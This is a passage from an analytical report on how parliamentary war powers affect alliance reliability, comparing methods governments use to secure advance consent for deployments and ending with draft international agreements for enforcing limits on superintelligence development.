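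Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government wants to keep its promise but cannot, as when it loses a parliamentary vote on sending troops. The ally loses the same troops as if the government had deliberately broken its word, but it should draw a different lesson. A government that breaks its word deliberately may do so again whatever the terms, whereas one that lost a vote might keep a smaller promise next time.

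Turkey's negotiations with the United States in 2003 showed the disadvantage of a small win-set (a narrow range of deals that parliament would approve) more clearly than the bargaining advantage. Turkey's negotiators held out for better terms, and parliament then refused to admit US troops.

Every government also has a reason to exaggerate the difficulties it faces at home. An ally can read a constitutional rule, but it can't easily check a minister's claim that parliament would never agree. A formal veto should therefore give a negotiator more leverage than a vague reference to public opinion, if the result of the vote is in doubt. A government whose parliament has approved every previous request will find it hard to use the next vote as a threat.

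### Why approval may make a promise firmer

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains how pressure at home can make a government more credible. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer audience costs, the political damage at home from breaking a public commitment. These costs discourage bluffing, so an adversary has more reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies may face higher audience costs than other states and so find it easier to show that they mean what they say.

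The argument extends to alliances if voters also punish leaders for abandoning a partner. Previous research suggests that they do, according to *Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva, 2023), an experimental study of how far democratic leaders can reduce this punishment. In the survey experiments on NATO described earlier, voters were also much more willing to defend a country that had a treaty with theirs. But audience costs push a government towards war only if it has made a commitment that its audience wants it to keep. Few British voters in 2013 would have punished David Cameron for disappointing President Obama over Syria, where Britain had promised nothing.

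Lisa Martin applied a similar argument to legislatures in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argued that governments make their promises less credible when they leave the legislature out of a negotiation, as they are often tempted to do to reach agreement more easily. Legislators who had no say in an agreement can later refuse the laws or money needed to carry it out. If they take part from the start, their objections emerge before the government commits itself, and foreign partners have better grounds for trusting the resulting agreement. Her evidence came from American executive agreements, economic sanctions, food aid and European Union law rather than wars.

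Approving an alliance treaty and approving a deployment are separate decisions that may be decades apart. Martin's argument applies most directly to the treaty. A parliament that can veto deployments decides again when the ally needs help, and by then it may have a different majority, or the same majority may have changed its mind. Approving the treaty makes the promise firmer only to the extent that later members feel bound by it.

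*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, emphasises this danger. Governments in democracies change regularly, and a new government may owe its position to people who gain little from its predecessor's commitments. Following foreign policy closely also takes more effort than most voters think worthwhile, which gives organised interest groups more influence over it. Earlier researchers had found that alliances between democracies last longer and took this as a sign of reliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch reply that democracies may sign formal treaties because their informal promises are weak. They therefore tested whether states intervened to help their allies, rather than how long alliances lasted, and found that democracies were less likely to intervene.

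### How often states have honoured alliances

According to Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, two of the first statistical studies found that states seldom honoured their alliances. Both were published in 1980. Alan Sabrosky found that states had done so in 27 per cent of cases, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 per cent. Both studies measured reliability by whether states joined their allies in war, although some alliances promise only consultation or neutrality.

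In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues counted only wars that met the conditions of an alliance treaty, and checked whether the ally had done what it promised. They found that states honoured 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1944. Leeds again found a rate of about 75 per cent for the same period in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003).

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in a 2018 study. The share of commitments that states honoured fell to 50 per cent overall and to 41.18 per cent for defence pacts, in which states promise military help to a member under attack. Storm found 59 relevant cases in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data from 1816 to 1944 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. At an overall rate of 41.18 per cent, states honoured 42 of those 102 commitments.

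Most of the failures came after the Second World War. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95 per cent for defence pacts without specifying the period. This is six cases out of 43, so it must be the rate from 1945 onwards. The other 36 successes then belong to the 59 earlier cases, a rate of 61 per cent.

The newest estimate is more favourable. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) collected updated data covering about two centuries and found that states fulfilled roughly two thirds of the alliances that wars invoked and violated the rest. They too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with more than two members, but traced the low figure for these larger alliances to a few closely related cases.

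| Study | Period | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | About 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all commitments | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | About two thirds |

### Why the estimates differ

The type of promise explains part of the gap. A state can keep a non-aggression pact by not attacking its partner, but a defence pact may require it to fight. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's result is therefore higher for all commitments than for defence pacts, and only the defence-pact result is much use for judging whether an ally will send help.

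A treaty's conditions can determine whether a war counts as a test of an ally's reliability. When Pakistan and India fought in 1971, the United States had two agreements with Pakistan. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization treaty obliged the Americans to respond only to communist aggression, so it did not apply. In their data, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the war as an American failure under the other agreement, a bilateral one from 1959.

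Their data record no American successes after 1945. Storm found that this result rests on five cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, which counts twice, and the war of 1971. The United States had promised to defend both Honduras and El Salvador, so it could not have fought beside one without fighting the other. In 1958 American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and the crisis subsided, but the escorts did not count as joining a war.

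A state counted as joining only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. A small ally that sent 600 soldiers and lost none would therefore count as having broken its promise. Storm objects that most American bilateral defence treaties do not specify how, or on what scale, each party must act. A country whose parliament voted to send weapons but not troops might therefore have complied with its treaty and still be counted as violating it.

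The choice between counting alliances and counting individual allies matters most when alliances are large. If the ally helps in each of four two-member alliances, but ten members of an eleven-member alliance abandon the eleventh, counting alliances gives four kept promises out of five, or 80 per cent, while counting allies gives four out of 14, or 29 per cent. Chiba and colleagues report estimates at both levels. This is also why a few related wars can change the record after 1945 so much.

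All these studies observe only alliances tested by war. If attackers prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, the tested alliances will be less reliable than the rest. For example, if 90 of 100 alliances would hold, and attackers test five of those and five of the other ten, the record will show 50 per cent reliability when the true figure is 90. This bias may have grown since 1945. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, wars tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active afterwards.

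NATO hardly appears in the data. Its members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attacker was not a state. The rate of 14 per cent since 1945 comes mostly from weaker alliances that failed to prevent a war, so it cannot be used to predict what NATO's members would do if Russia attacked one of them.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

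Leeds found that non-democratic states were more likely than democracies to violate their alliances between 1816 and 1944, which contradicts Gartzke and Gleditsch. Major powers were also more likely to do so. She argues that both groups lose less by breaking a promise. But she also found that changes in a state's power or in the way it made policy strongly predicted violations. This partly supports Gartzke and Gleditsch, because it shows that states are less likely to keep promises when the political conditions behind them change.

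Democracies may owe their better record as allies to geography. In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (2023), Nieman and Gibler argue that peaceful surroundings help produce both democracy and cooperation. Many democracies are in regions such as Western Europe, where states have settled their old territorial disputes. States in more dangerous regions build larger armies and concentrate power, which favours authoritarian government. After accounting for the strategic environment, Nieman and Gibler found that democracies were no more reliable than other states.

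Part of their explanation is that alliances in peaceful regions are seldom tested, so their members have few chances to break them. This alone would reduce the number of broken promises but not the proportion broken when war comes. The explanation therefore also depends on their second finding, that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments in dangerous surroundings. Their example is France, a democracy that abandoned its democratic ally Czechoslovakia in 1938.

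Comparing democracies with autocracies can't show whether a parliamentary veto makes an ally less reliable, because not all democracies have one. Britain and Germany are both democracies, but only Germany's government legally needs parliament's consent to deploy troops.

### Parliamentary powers and the Iraq war

In *Parliamentary War Powers* (2010), Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall sorted the 25 countries that were in the European Union or about to join it in early 2003 into five classes, according to parliament's power over the use of force. They considered the right to veto deployments, control of budgets, oversight, public debate and the power to dismiss the government. Parliaments in Austria, Finland and Germany had "very strong" powers, while those in Britain, France and Greece had "very weak" ones. Morgan notes that 15 of the 25 fell into the top two classes.

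Countries with stronger parliaments were significantly less involved in the Iraq war. Most citizens in every European country opposed taking part without a UN mandate, so differences in majority opinion can't easily explain why some governments joined and others did not. This makes Iraq a good test of whether a strong parliament helps voters restrain their government.

But Dieterich and colleagues measured parliamentary power in a way that weakens the test. They counted neutrality laws as part of a parliament's power, reasoning that parliament can strengthen or abolish them. Austria and Finland belonged to no military alliance in 2003 and were unlikely to join the invasion of Iraq, whatever other powers their parliaments had. Counting neutrality laws therefore makes a correlation between "strong" parliaments and staying out of the war more likely.

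Several individual countries also fit the theory badly. France had one of the weakest parliaments but still opposed the war, because its president did. Germany had one of the strongest, but its government also opposed the war and would have stayed out even without a parliamentary veto. Denmark joined even though its parliament had the power to veto participation and its voters opposed it. Mello and Peters (2018), in *Parliaments in security policy*, point out that parliaments with the same power in Bulgaria and the Baltic states also authorised participation.

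### Wagner's comparison of five missions

*Is there a parliamentary peace?* (Wagner 2018) provides a broader basis for a general rule than a study of one war. It compares participation in five operations: the Kosovo campaign of 1999, Enduring Freedom in Afghanistan from 2001, the Iraq war, the Libyan campaign of 2011 and the campaign against Islamic State. For each operation, it covers between 25 and 35 countries, drawn from NATO members and the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with non-members.

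Morgan quotes him describing the evidence that vetoes reduced participation as "modest". Countries with weaker parliamentary rights were more likely to take part in some of the missions, but Mello and Peters report that this was not the case for Enduring Freedom and Iraq.

Wagner explains the exceptions by how governments understood the missions. If governments see an operation as a test of solidarity, domestic constraints "can be trumped by alliance politics". Members of parliament may approve a mission they dislike because they think a refusal would damage the alliance. The explanation is persuasive for Enduring Freedom, which began after the United States was attacked and NATO invoked Article 5 for the only time.

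The role of solidarity is less obvious for Iraq, where no treaty required help and NATO was divided. Solidarity with the United States may still have mattered to some countries. The Baltic states were about to join NATO in 2003 and had good reason to show Washington that they would be useful members. Refusing was less risky for France and Germany, which already belonged. If these considerations affected their decisions, a veto is least likely to stop a mission in countries that depend most on the ally making the request.

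Research on the campaign against Islamic State points in the same direction. Tim Haesebrouck found in 2016 that the absence of parliamentary war powers was one of the conditions behind participation. In 2018 he studied the air strikes using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. He concluded, in a passage Morgan quotes, that the prospect of "legislative meddling" did not keep states out if they faced a strong threat and valued the alliance highly.

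Wagner's null result for Iraq appears to contradict the earlier finding by Dieterich and colleagues, but both could be right if strong parliaments reduced what countries contributed without keeping them out altogether. Wagner studied whether a country took part, while Dieterich and colleagues studied how deeply each country was involved. They also used a different group of countries and a broader measure of parliamentary power.

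The small number of countries also limits how much a null result can prove. If ten of 30 countries had a veto and 40 per cent of them joined a mission, compared with 70 per cent of the other 20, the veto might well be having a large effect. But the margin of error on that 30-point difference would be about 36 points either way, so a researcher could not rule out chance. Wagner's results for Enduring Freedom and Iraq are consistent with no effect or with one large enough for an ally to notice.

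Comparing only which countries took part can also miss how parliaments affect a mission after they approve it. *Peaceful legislatures?*, a study of Germany and Italy, shows that parliaments influence both whether governments send forces and how they use them. Morgan describes Saideman and Auerswald's research on caveats in Afghanistan, which found that coalition governments restricted their troops more than presidents or single-party governments did. A country that sends aircraft only for reconnaissance may appear in the data as a full participant, even if its ally had asked for bombers.

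### What the comparisons cannot separate

Countries with vetoes differ from other countries in ways that also affect whether they fight. Peters and Wagner found that countries with vetoes tend to face less external threat, so they may have less need to please a powerful ally. Mello and Peters point out that many also have constitutional limits on the use of force or a political culture of military restraint. All three conditions apply to Germany. If German governments would be cautious anyway, a simple comparison of countries with and without vetoes would overstate the Bundestag's influence.

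Past wars could create the same problem. A country that suffered a military disaster might give its parliament a veto and also become more reluctant to fight, so the veto and the reluctance could occur together without one causing the other. Peters and Wagner could not confirm a link between failed operations and vetoes in the early version of their study, but Morgan reports that they found plausible evidence of one in the version published in 2014.

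The five new members that weakened their parliaments' vetoes around the time they joined NATO may have done so because they wanted to be useful to the alliance. If so, they would probably have joined more missions than other countries even under their old rules, and a study that compares them with countries that kept a veto will exaggerate the veto's effect. Including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reduces this bias somewhat, because they were also eager allies but kept their vetoes.

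Parliamentary votes are a worse measure than participation, because governments seldom propose missions that they expect parliament to reject. Defeats tend to occur when a government misjudges its parliament, as Turkey's did in 2003. Mello and Peters note that Britain's did the same in 2013. Counting defeats therefore leaves out the missions that governments never proposed because they expected to lose the vote.

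Participation data avoid part of this problem because they count a country that never proposed a mission as one that stayed out. But they don't show whether its government feared defeat in parliament or simply opposed the war. Vote counts therefore probably understate the effect of vetoes, while comparisons of participation may overstate it. Mello and Peters add that researchers in this field have relied mostly on correlations and have almost never used experiments or traced individual decisions closely enough to establish causes.

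The largest gap in the research is that there is little direct evidence on whether parliamentary vetoes make states less likely to keep their treaties. The alliance studies examine whether states kept their treaties, but they compare types of government rather than parliaments with and without vetoes. The studies of vetoes examine operations that countries were mostly free to decline. A country that stayed out of Iraq did not break a promise, so we can't infer much about its reliability from its absence.

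Enduring Freedom comes closest to filling that gap, because NATO's members had formally declared that the attack on the United States fell under Article 5. Wagner found no sign that vetoes kept countries out of the operation. This is some evidence that parliaments treat a treaty obligation differently from an optional war, but it comes from one mission, which began within weeks of an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people.

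## How governments obtain consent in advance

Turkey's parliament refused in 2003, when American ships were already waiting off the coast. Governments can try to avoid a late refusal by getting parliament's consent before an ally asks for help, by arranging the vote so that members find it hard to refuse, or by acting first and asking afterwards. Consent that makes a deployment lawful or quick may not last once casualties or expenses mount, so an ally needs to know what each method provides.

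### Ratifying a treaty that names the duty

On 5 November 2026 Turkey's parliament approved the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement, under which Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. The vote was 279 to 119, and almost 200 of the 592 members did not take part, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s parliament ratifies Mecca pact in boost to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The governing AKP and its nationalist ally cast 246 of the votes in favour, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Turkish parliament approves Mecca defense pact amid Middle East war* (2026), so they did not need the 25 from the opposition CHP.

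The Turkish parliament's vote to ratify the Makkah defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan did not authorise sending any troops. Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament approves defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan* reports that the government told members in an explanatory memorandum that the mutual-defence clause would not operate automatically, and that each country would act under its own constitution and laws after consulting the others. The Defence Ministry had said that a deployment would need separate authorisation. In an interview in Al-Monitor's *Turkey planning mandate to send military personnel to Saudi Arabia* (2026), a member of the governing party promised that a mandate would follow once parliament had approved the pact. Parliament had not yet held that second vote when Reuters reported the ratification in *Turkiye's parliament ratifies Makkah defence pact, clearing way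 for military support* (2026).

The opposition had feared that the government would use Article 92's exemption for treaty obligations to avoid the second vote. The memorandum also makes that harder. Ministers told parliament that the pact obliges Turkey to help but lets it decide how, so they could hardly argue later that it required them to send soldiers. The first vote therefore secured Saudi Arabia a promise of assistance but no particular forces.

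The treaty has no expiry date, and a member can leave only after ten years, with three months' notice. The bar on leaving was a focus of the debate, according to Euronews' *Mekke Anlaşması TBMM'de* (2026). A future parliament with a different majority would still have a duty to assist, though it could refuse to send troops. The defence minister, Yaşar Güler, had said he did not foresee any conflict with the Houthis, but an opposition member, Murat Emir, told parliament that the government wanted the pact so it could send Turkish soldiers "to the deserts of Yemen".

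A treaty's meaning may also change after parliament has approved it. The Bundestag consented to the North Atlantic Treaty in 1955, when NATO's task was to defend its members' territory. NATO's 1999 Strategic Concept added crisis operations, and the German government did not submit it to the Bundestag. Paulus (2002), in *Quo vadis Democratic Control*, describes how the left-wing PDS went to court, calling this a "treaty on wheels" that had moved beyond what the Bundestag had approved. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the government, noting that the Bundestag still had other means of control, including a vote on each deployment. Paulus thought the court had given the government too much freedom. The court's answer is less reassuring where parliament has no such vote, because approving the treaty may be the only formal decision its members make.

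### Standing mandates, with and without an end date

A standing mandate authorises a type of operation for a period, so the government can respond to a request without another vote. Turkey's parliament has approved operations in northern Iraq since 2007 and in Syria since 2012. In October 2014 it merged the two mandates and allowed foreign forces to use Turkish territory against the same threats. The government therefore did not need a new vote in July 2015 to open Incirlik air base to American aircraft bombing Islamic State. A vote might well have passed anyway, because the request was much smaller than the one parliament had failed to approve in 2003 and Islamic State was attacking Turkey itself.

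Turkey's parliament has renewed the mandate repeatedly, including for two years in 2021 and three in 2025. Longer terms give members fewer chances to reconsider. The Bundestag's close vote on the Irini mission showed that renewal isn't always a formality. A standing mandate saves an ally time, but the ally has to plan around its end date, which an adversary can also look up.

The United States has a standing authorisation that names no country and has no end date. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a resolution allowing the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. The Senate approved it by 98 votes to none and the House by 420 to 1.

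President Obama's two decisions on Syria show how far this authorisation could stretch. In 2013 he asked Congress for new authority to strike the Syrian government, which had played no part in the 2001 attacks. A year later he began bombing Islamic State in Syria under the 2001 resolution. His lawyers argued that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although by then it had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. In February 2015 Obama asked Congress for a specific authorisation against Islamic State, but Congress never passed one and the bombing continued. Few of the members who voted for the 2001 resolution can have expected it to authorise a war in Syria, but Obama's successors also relied on it, so for allies it has been a durable form of consent.

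### Egypt's authorisation before a request

In October 2026 President Sisi asked Egypt's parliament to let him support Saudi Arabia militarily "if requested", as Al-Monitor's *Egypt parliament authorises military support to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported. Parliament gave its approval on 26 October by the two-thirds majority that Article 152 of the constitution requires. Neither government had announced a formal Saudi request for troops, according to the Reuters report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Egyptian Parliament approves military support for Saudi Arabia* (2026).

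Egypt's parliament is full of Sisi's supporters, but it held three closed sessions and postponed the vote twice before approving military support. *Egypt's parliament authorizes military support for Saudi Arabia* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) attributes the delay to growing public wariness about Yemen, where Egypt fought a long and costly war in the 1960s. Diplomacy may also have contributed, since the foreign minister and the intelligence chief travelled to Riyadh during the delay to deliver a letter from Sisi to the crown prince. That week, Sisi assured Egyptians that he would defend Saudi territory but would not attack Yemen.

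Egypt's parliament said only that at least two thirds had voted in favour. Yet Egypt Independent's *Egypt parliament approves authorizing president to send troops to Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a roll-call vote that made each member's position identifiable. If both accounts are right, the government could see how members voted but the public could not. This is nearly the reverse of Turkey's secret ballot in March 2003, which protected rebels from their own leaders. A closed roll call exposes members to government pressure and makes it harder for voters to hold them responsible.

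The authorisation allows "all necessary measures", but only to help Saudi Arabia defend itself. Parliament's statement did not specify what support Egypt would give, and one member told AFP that the discussions had been "surface-level without details". A regional official expected Egypt to send air defences and aircraft. Sisi promised not to attack Yemen, but that was a political assurance, and it is unclear whether the authorisation itself would rule out a strike on a Houthi missile launcher there. Earlier that year, British ministers had described American strikes on Iranian launchers as "defensive".

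The vote lets Sisi legally send forces as soon as Saudi Arabia asks. It may also have had some value as a warning. The speaker of the Houthi-run parliament in Yemen had publicly urged Egypt's members to vote against sending forces, which suggests that the Houthis took the prospect seriously. Outsiders can't tell how long the support will last, because they know neither the margin of the vote nor what members said.

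A government that obtains advance permission also loses an excuse for refusing its allies. Before the vote, Sisi could have told the Saudis that parliament would not let him help. Now he would have to refuse them himself, and Saudi Arabia supplies Egypt with billions of dollars in aid and investment.

### Acting first under an emergency clause

Germany relied on the emergency exception in its law when it began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, the day after the Taliban took the city. The Bundestag approved the operation on 25 August, the day before the last German evacuation flights left.

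The soldiers could not reasonably have waited for a vote. But by the time members voted, they could influence little of what happened, and refusing would have meant abandoning people at the airport. In a longer operation, a late vote would have more practical effect, but members would hesitate to recall troops on whom an ally already depended. The method therefore lets governments act immediately, but the deployment is only provisionally legal until parliament approves it. Members may then support the mission more because withdrawing is difficult than because they agree with it.

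### Tying the vote to the government's survival

Gerhard Schröder used a vote of confidence to obtain parliament's consent for Germany's part in Enduring Freedom, the American-led campaign that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. His government of Social Democrats and Greens proposed to contribute up to 3,900 soldiers. Paulus notes that this was Germany's first military operation outside Europe since the Second World War, apart from humanitarian contributions to UN missions.

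Schröder had enough votes to approve the deployment because the main opposition parties supported it. But some members of his own coalition did not, and he wanted a majority that did not depend on the opposition. On 16 November 2001 he combined the decision with a vote of confidence under Article 68 of the Basic Law, which requires a majority of all members, then 334 of 666. He won by 336 votes to 326.

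The vote poorly reflected members' views of the mission. The conservatives and liberals supported the deployment but voted against it because a yes vote would also have expressed confidence in Schröder. Eight Greens opposed the deployment, but four of them voted yes to save the government. If all eight had voted no, Schröder would have had 332 votes and lost. Paulus notes that a considerable number of members declared in writing that they still opposed sending troops but were voting to support the government. He argues that Schröder gave up strong parliamentary backing and denied the public a serious debate. He thought even the foreign minister's speech would have been better suited to a party convention.

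Paulus is right about the debate, but Schröder did gain from the confidence vote. His coalition held, and the United States got a German contribution from a government that might otherwise have begun to break up over it. A confidence vote is mainly useful for disciplining a government's own members, as Erdoğan also found in October 2003. It tends to drive away opposition members who would have voted for the mission on its own. It also secures only the first approval, and reluctant supporters can change sides when the mandate comes up for renewal and the government's survival is no longer at stake. If the government loses the confidence vote, the ally may lose the troops and also the government that wanted to send them.

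### Splitting a request

A government can also split a large request into parts and seek approval for the least controversial part first. Turkey's government did this in 2003, winning the vote on upgrading bases but losing the later vote on admitting troops.

Splitting a request into two votes gives the government two chances to lose, so it helps the government only if the first vote makes the second easier to win. Suppose a government has a 0.7 chance of winning a single vote. If it splits the request and has a 0.95 chance of winning the first vote, it needs at least a 0.74 chance of winning the second (0.7 ÷ 0.95) to be better off. Winning the first vote might help by getting members used to the operation or by making refusal look wasteful once work has begun. In Turkey, resentment at the early arrival of American equipment may instead have made the second vote harder to win.

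Turkey's separate votes on the Mecca pact and on troops are a more open version of the same method. Ministers announced both steps beforehand, so members who approved the pact had reason to expect a further decision. Splitting a decision is harder to defend if members learn only later that what they approved was the first step toward a larger commitment.

### What a broad authorisation takes away

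The democratic objection to advance consent is that members of parliament should judge each war on its facts, including who the enemy is, what force might achieve and what it might cost. They cannot do this before those facts exist. The Egyptian Social Democratic Party raised this objection when it said its 11 members would abstain because it knew too little about the mission's objectives, scope, duration and costs. Barbara Lee, the only member of Congress to vote against the 2001 resolution, had likewise warned against an open-ended war.

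Defenders of advance consent can reply that limits on time, place and purpose preserve parliament's judgment. Members decide what they would accept, and the government must return to parliament if it wants more. Members may even judge better this way because, unlike the Turkish members who voted on 1 March 2003, they have no ally waiting and no troops already in danger.

The reply is a good one, but it depends on who applies the limits. A limit on the purpose of military action is the easiest to stretch, because the government usually interprets it first. The 2001 resolution required a connection with the September attacks, but presidents extended it to groups that had no direct part in them. A limit on where forces may act is easier to check, though it does little to control what happens inside the permitted area. An end date needs no interpretation and probably does the most of the three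 to keep the vote meaningful, but both the American resolution and the Mecca pact lack one.

### The methods compared

| Method and example | Mainly secures | Speed when help is needed | Scope | Risk of later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: Mecca pact, 2026 | A lasting duty to assist | Slow if troops need another vote | Broad, with the form of help left open | Low for the treaty; parliament may still refuse troops |
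| Renewable mandate: Turkey on Iraq and Syria | Legality and speed | Fast | Set by the mandate | Returns at each renewal |
| Authorisation without an end date: United States, 2001 | Legality and speed | Fast | Likely to widen | Low, because Congress would have to repeal it |
| Authorisation before a request: Egypt, 2026 | Legality and speed | Fast | Broad within a defensive purpose | Hard to judge, since the vote was closed |
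| Emergency clause: Germany in Kabul, 2021 | Speed | Immediate | Narrow | Real in law, but members hesitate to recall troops |
| Confidence vote: Germany, 2001 | A first yes | No faster than an ordinary vote | One deployment | Moderate, as reluctant supporters may defect later |
| Split request: Turkey, 2003 | A first yes | Slower, with several votes | Grows with each step | High, because any later vote can fail |

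## What enforcing limits on AI would ask of partners

As of early December 2026, no agreement in effect provides for states to use force together against an AI project. A government that wanted its parliament's consent in advance, as the Egyptian and Turkish governments did that autumn, would have no treaty to put to a vote. Researchers have drafted several arrangements that could fill this gap, and they would require very different things of partners.

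### The agreements that exist

In September 2026 leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). That month the United States and China also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

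Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

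Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended two days later without a mandate for binding rules. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

The Council of Europe has a binding AI treaty, with 21 signatories by June 2026, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). By the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database had recorded one, by the European Union (*Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*).

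The UN Security Council could in principle authorise force against an AI project that it judged a threat to peace, but the United States and China, which lead in AI development, can each veto its resolutions.

### A treaty that permits force

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects artificial superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10²². Members would have to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into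 supervised facilities.

Article XI requires a government accused of breaking the rules to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the case can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the council found a violation, it could demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

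Article XII defines Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is building ASI, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's rules. The target need not have joined the treaty. Force is a last resort, so except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also state publicly, as soon as security permits, what it is attacking and when it will stop.

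Because members "may" act, a parliament that refused to send aircraft would not put its country in breach. Some older defence treaties allow similar discretion. White & Case argue in the memorandum on guarantees for Ukraine that a state may lawfully decide against military help under America's 1950s pact with Australia and New Zealand. NATO's members, by contrast, promised that each "will assist" in some way.

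Members would still have a weaker duty under Article I to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against countries outside the treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A country could meet this duty by not interfering, so refusing a base would probably be lawful. Closing its airspace to the aircraft involved, as Spain did in March 2026, would look much more like impeding enforcement.

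The draft also restricts what a parliament could do after another country's strike. Under paragraph 8 of Article XII, members may not treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. A parliament that ratified the treaty would keep its say over its own country's forces but give up much of its power to punish an ally for an attack it thought reckless. Its government could complain to the Executive Council, which reviews every Protective Action. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

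That review comes after a strike, and members don't need the coalition's permission beforehand. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines in Article XI are short enough for members to wait for a ruling. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Changing course after an election would have serious consequences. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could itself become a target if it seemed to be pursuing ASI. Spain did not face comparable consequences when it left the Iraq coalition in 2004.

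MIRI's researchers describe the purpose of force in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their notes on Article XII treat the threat of force as part of a "deterrence regime" at the core of the agreement. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some governments and companies would want ASI too much to be deterred, so its model is a wartime alliance that had to defeat its enemy, such as the one against Hitler. A threat that works may never require a partner's bases or a vote in its parliament, but a campaign to defeat determined violators would probably require both.

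### Penalties applied in unison

Amadori and colleagues designed an agreement that could start without the United States or China. They wrote it for middle powers, countries that can neither compete seriously in a race to artificial superintelligence nor stop such a race on their own. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population.

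Europeans would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU, Britain and Turkey together have roughly 600 million people, about 7 per cent of the world's population. They would need India, or about four countries the size of Indonesia, to reach the threshold.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance which kinds of research were too dangerous and what penalty each would bring. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. Members would apply each penalty "in unison", so that outsiders could predict the response and any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

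Domestic delays would damage this plan more than MIRI's. Suppose ten members are due to impose an embargo on the same day, but three must wait for a domestic decision. If the target retaliates against the other seven and they share the harm equally, each one's share rises from a tenth to a seventh, an increase of 43 per cent. Members that could act at once would then have a reason to wait for the others.

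The plan provides for force only in extreme cases. The coalition would treat the most dangerous research as a threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could claim a right of self-defence. Amadori and colleagues accept that even full economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes ASI is within reach.

### Sabotage without a coalition

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project for their own safety, and that this threat would discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

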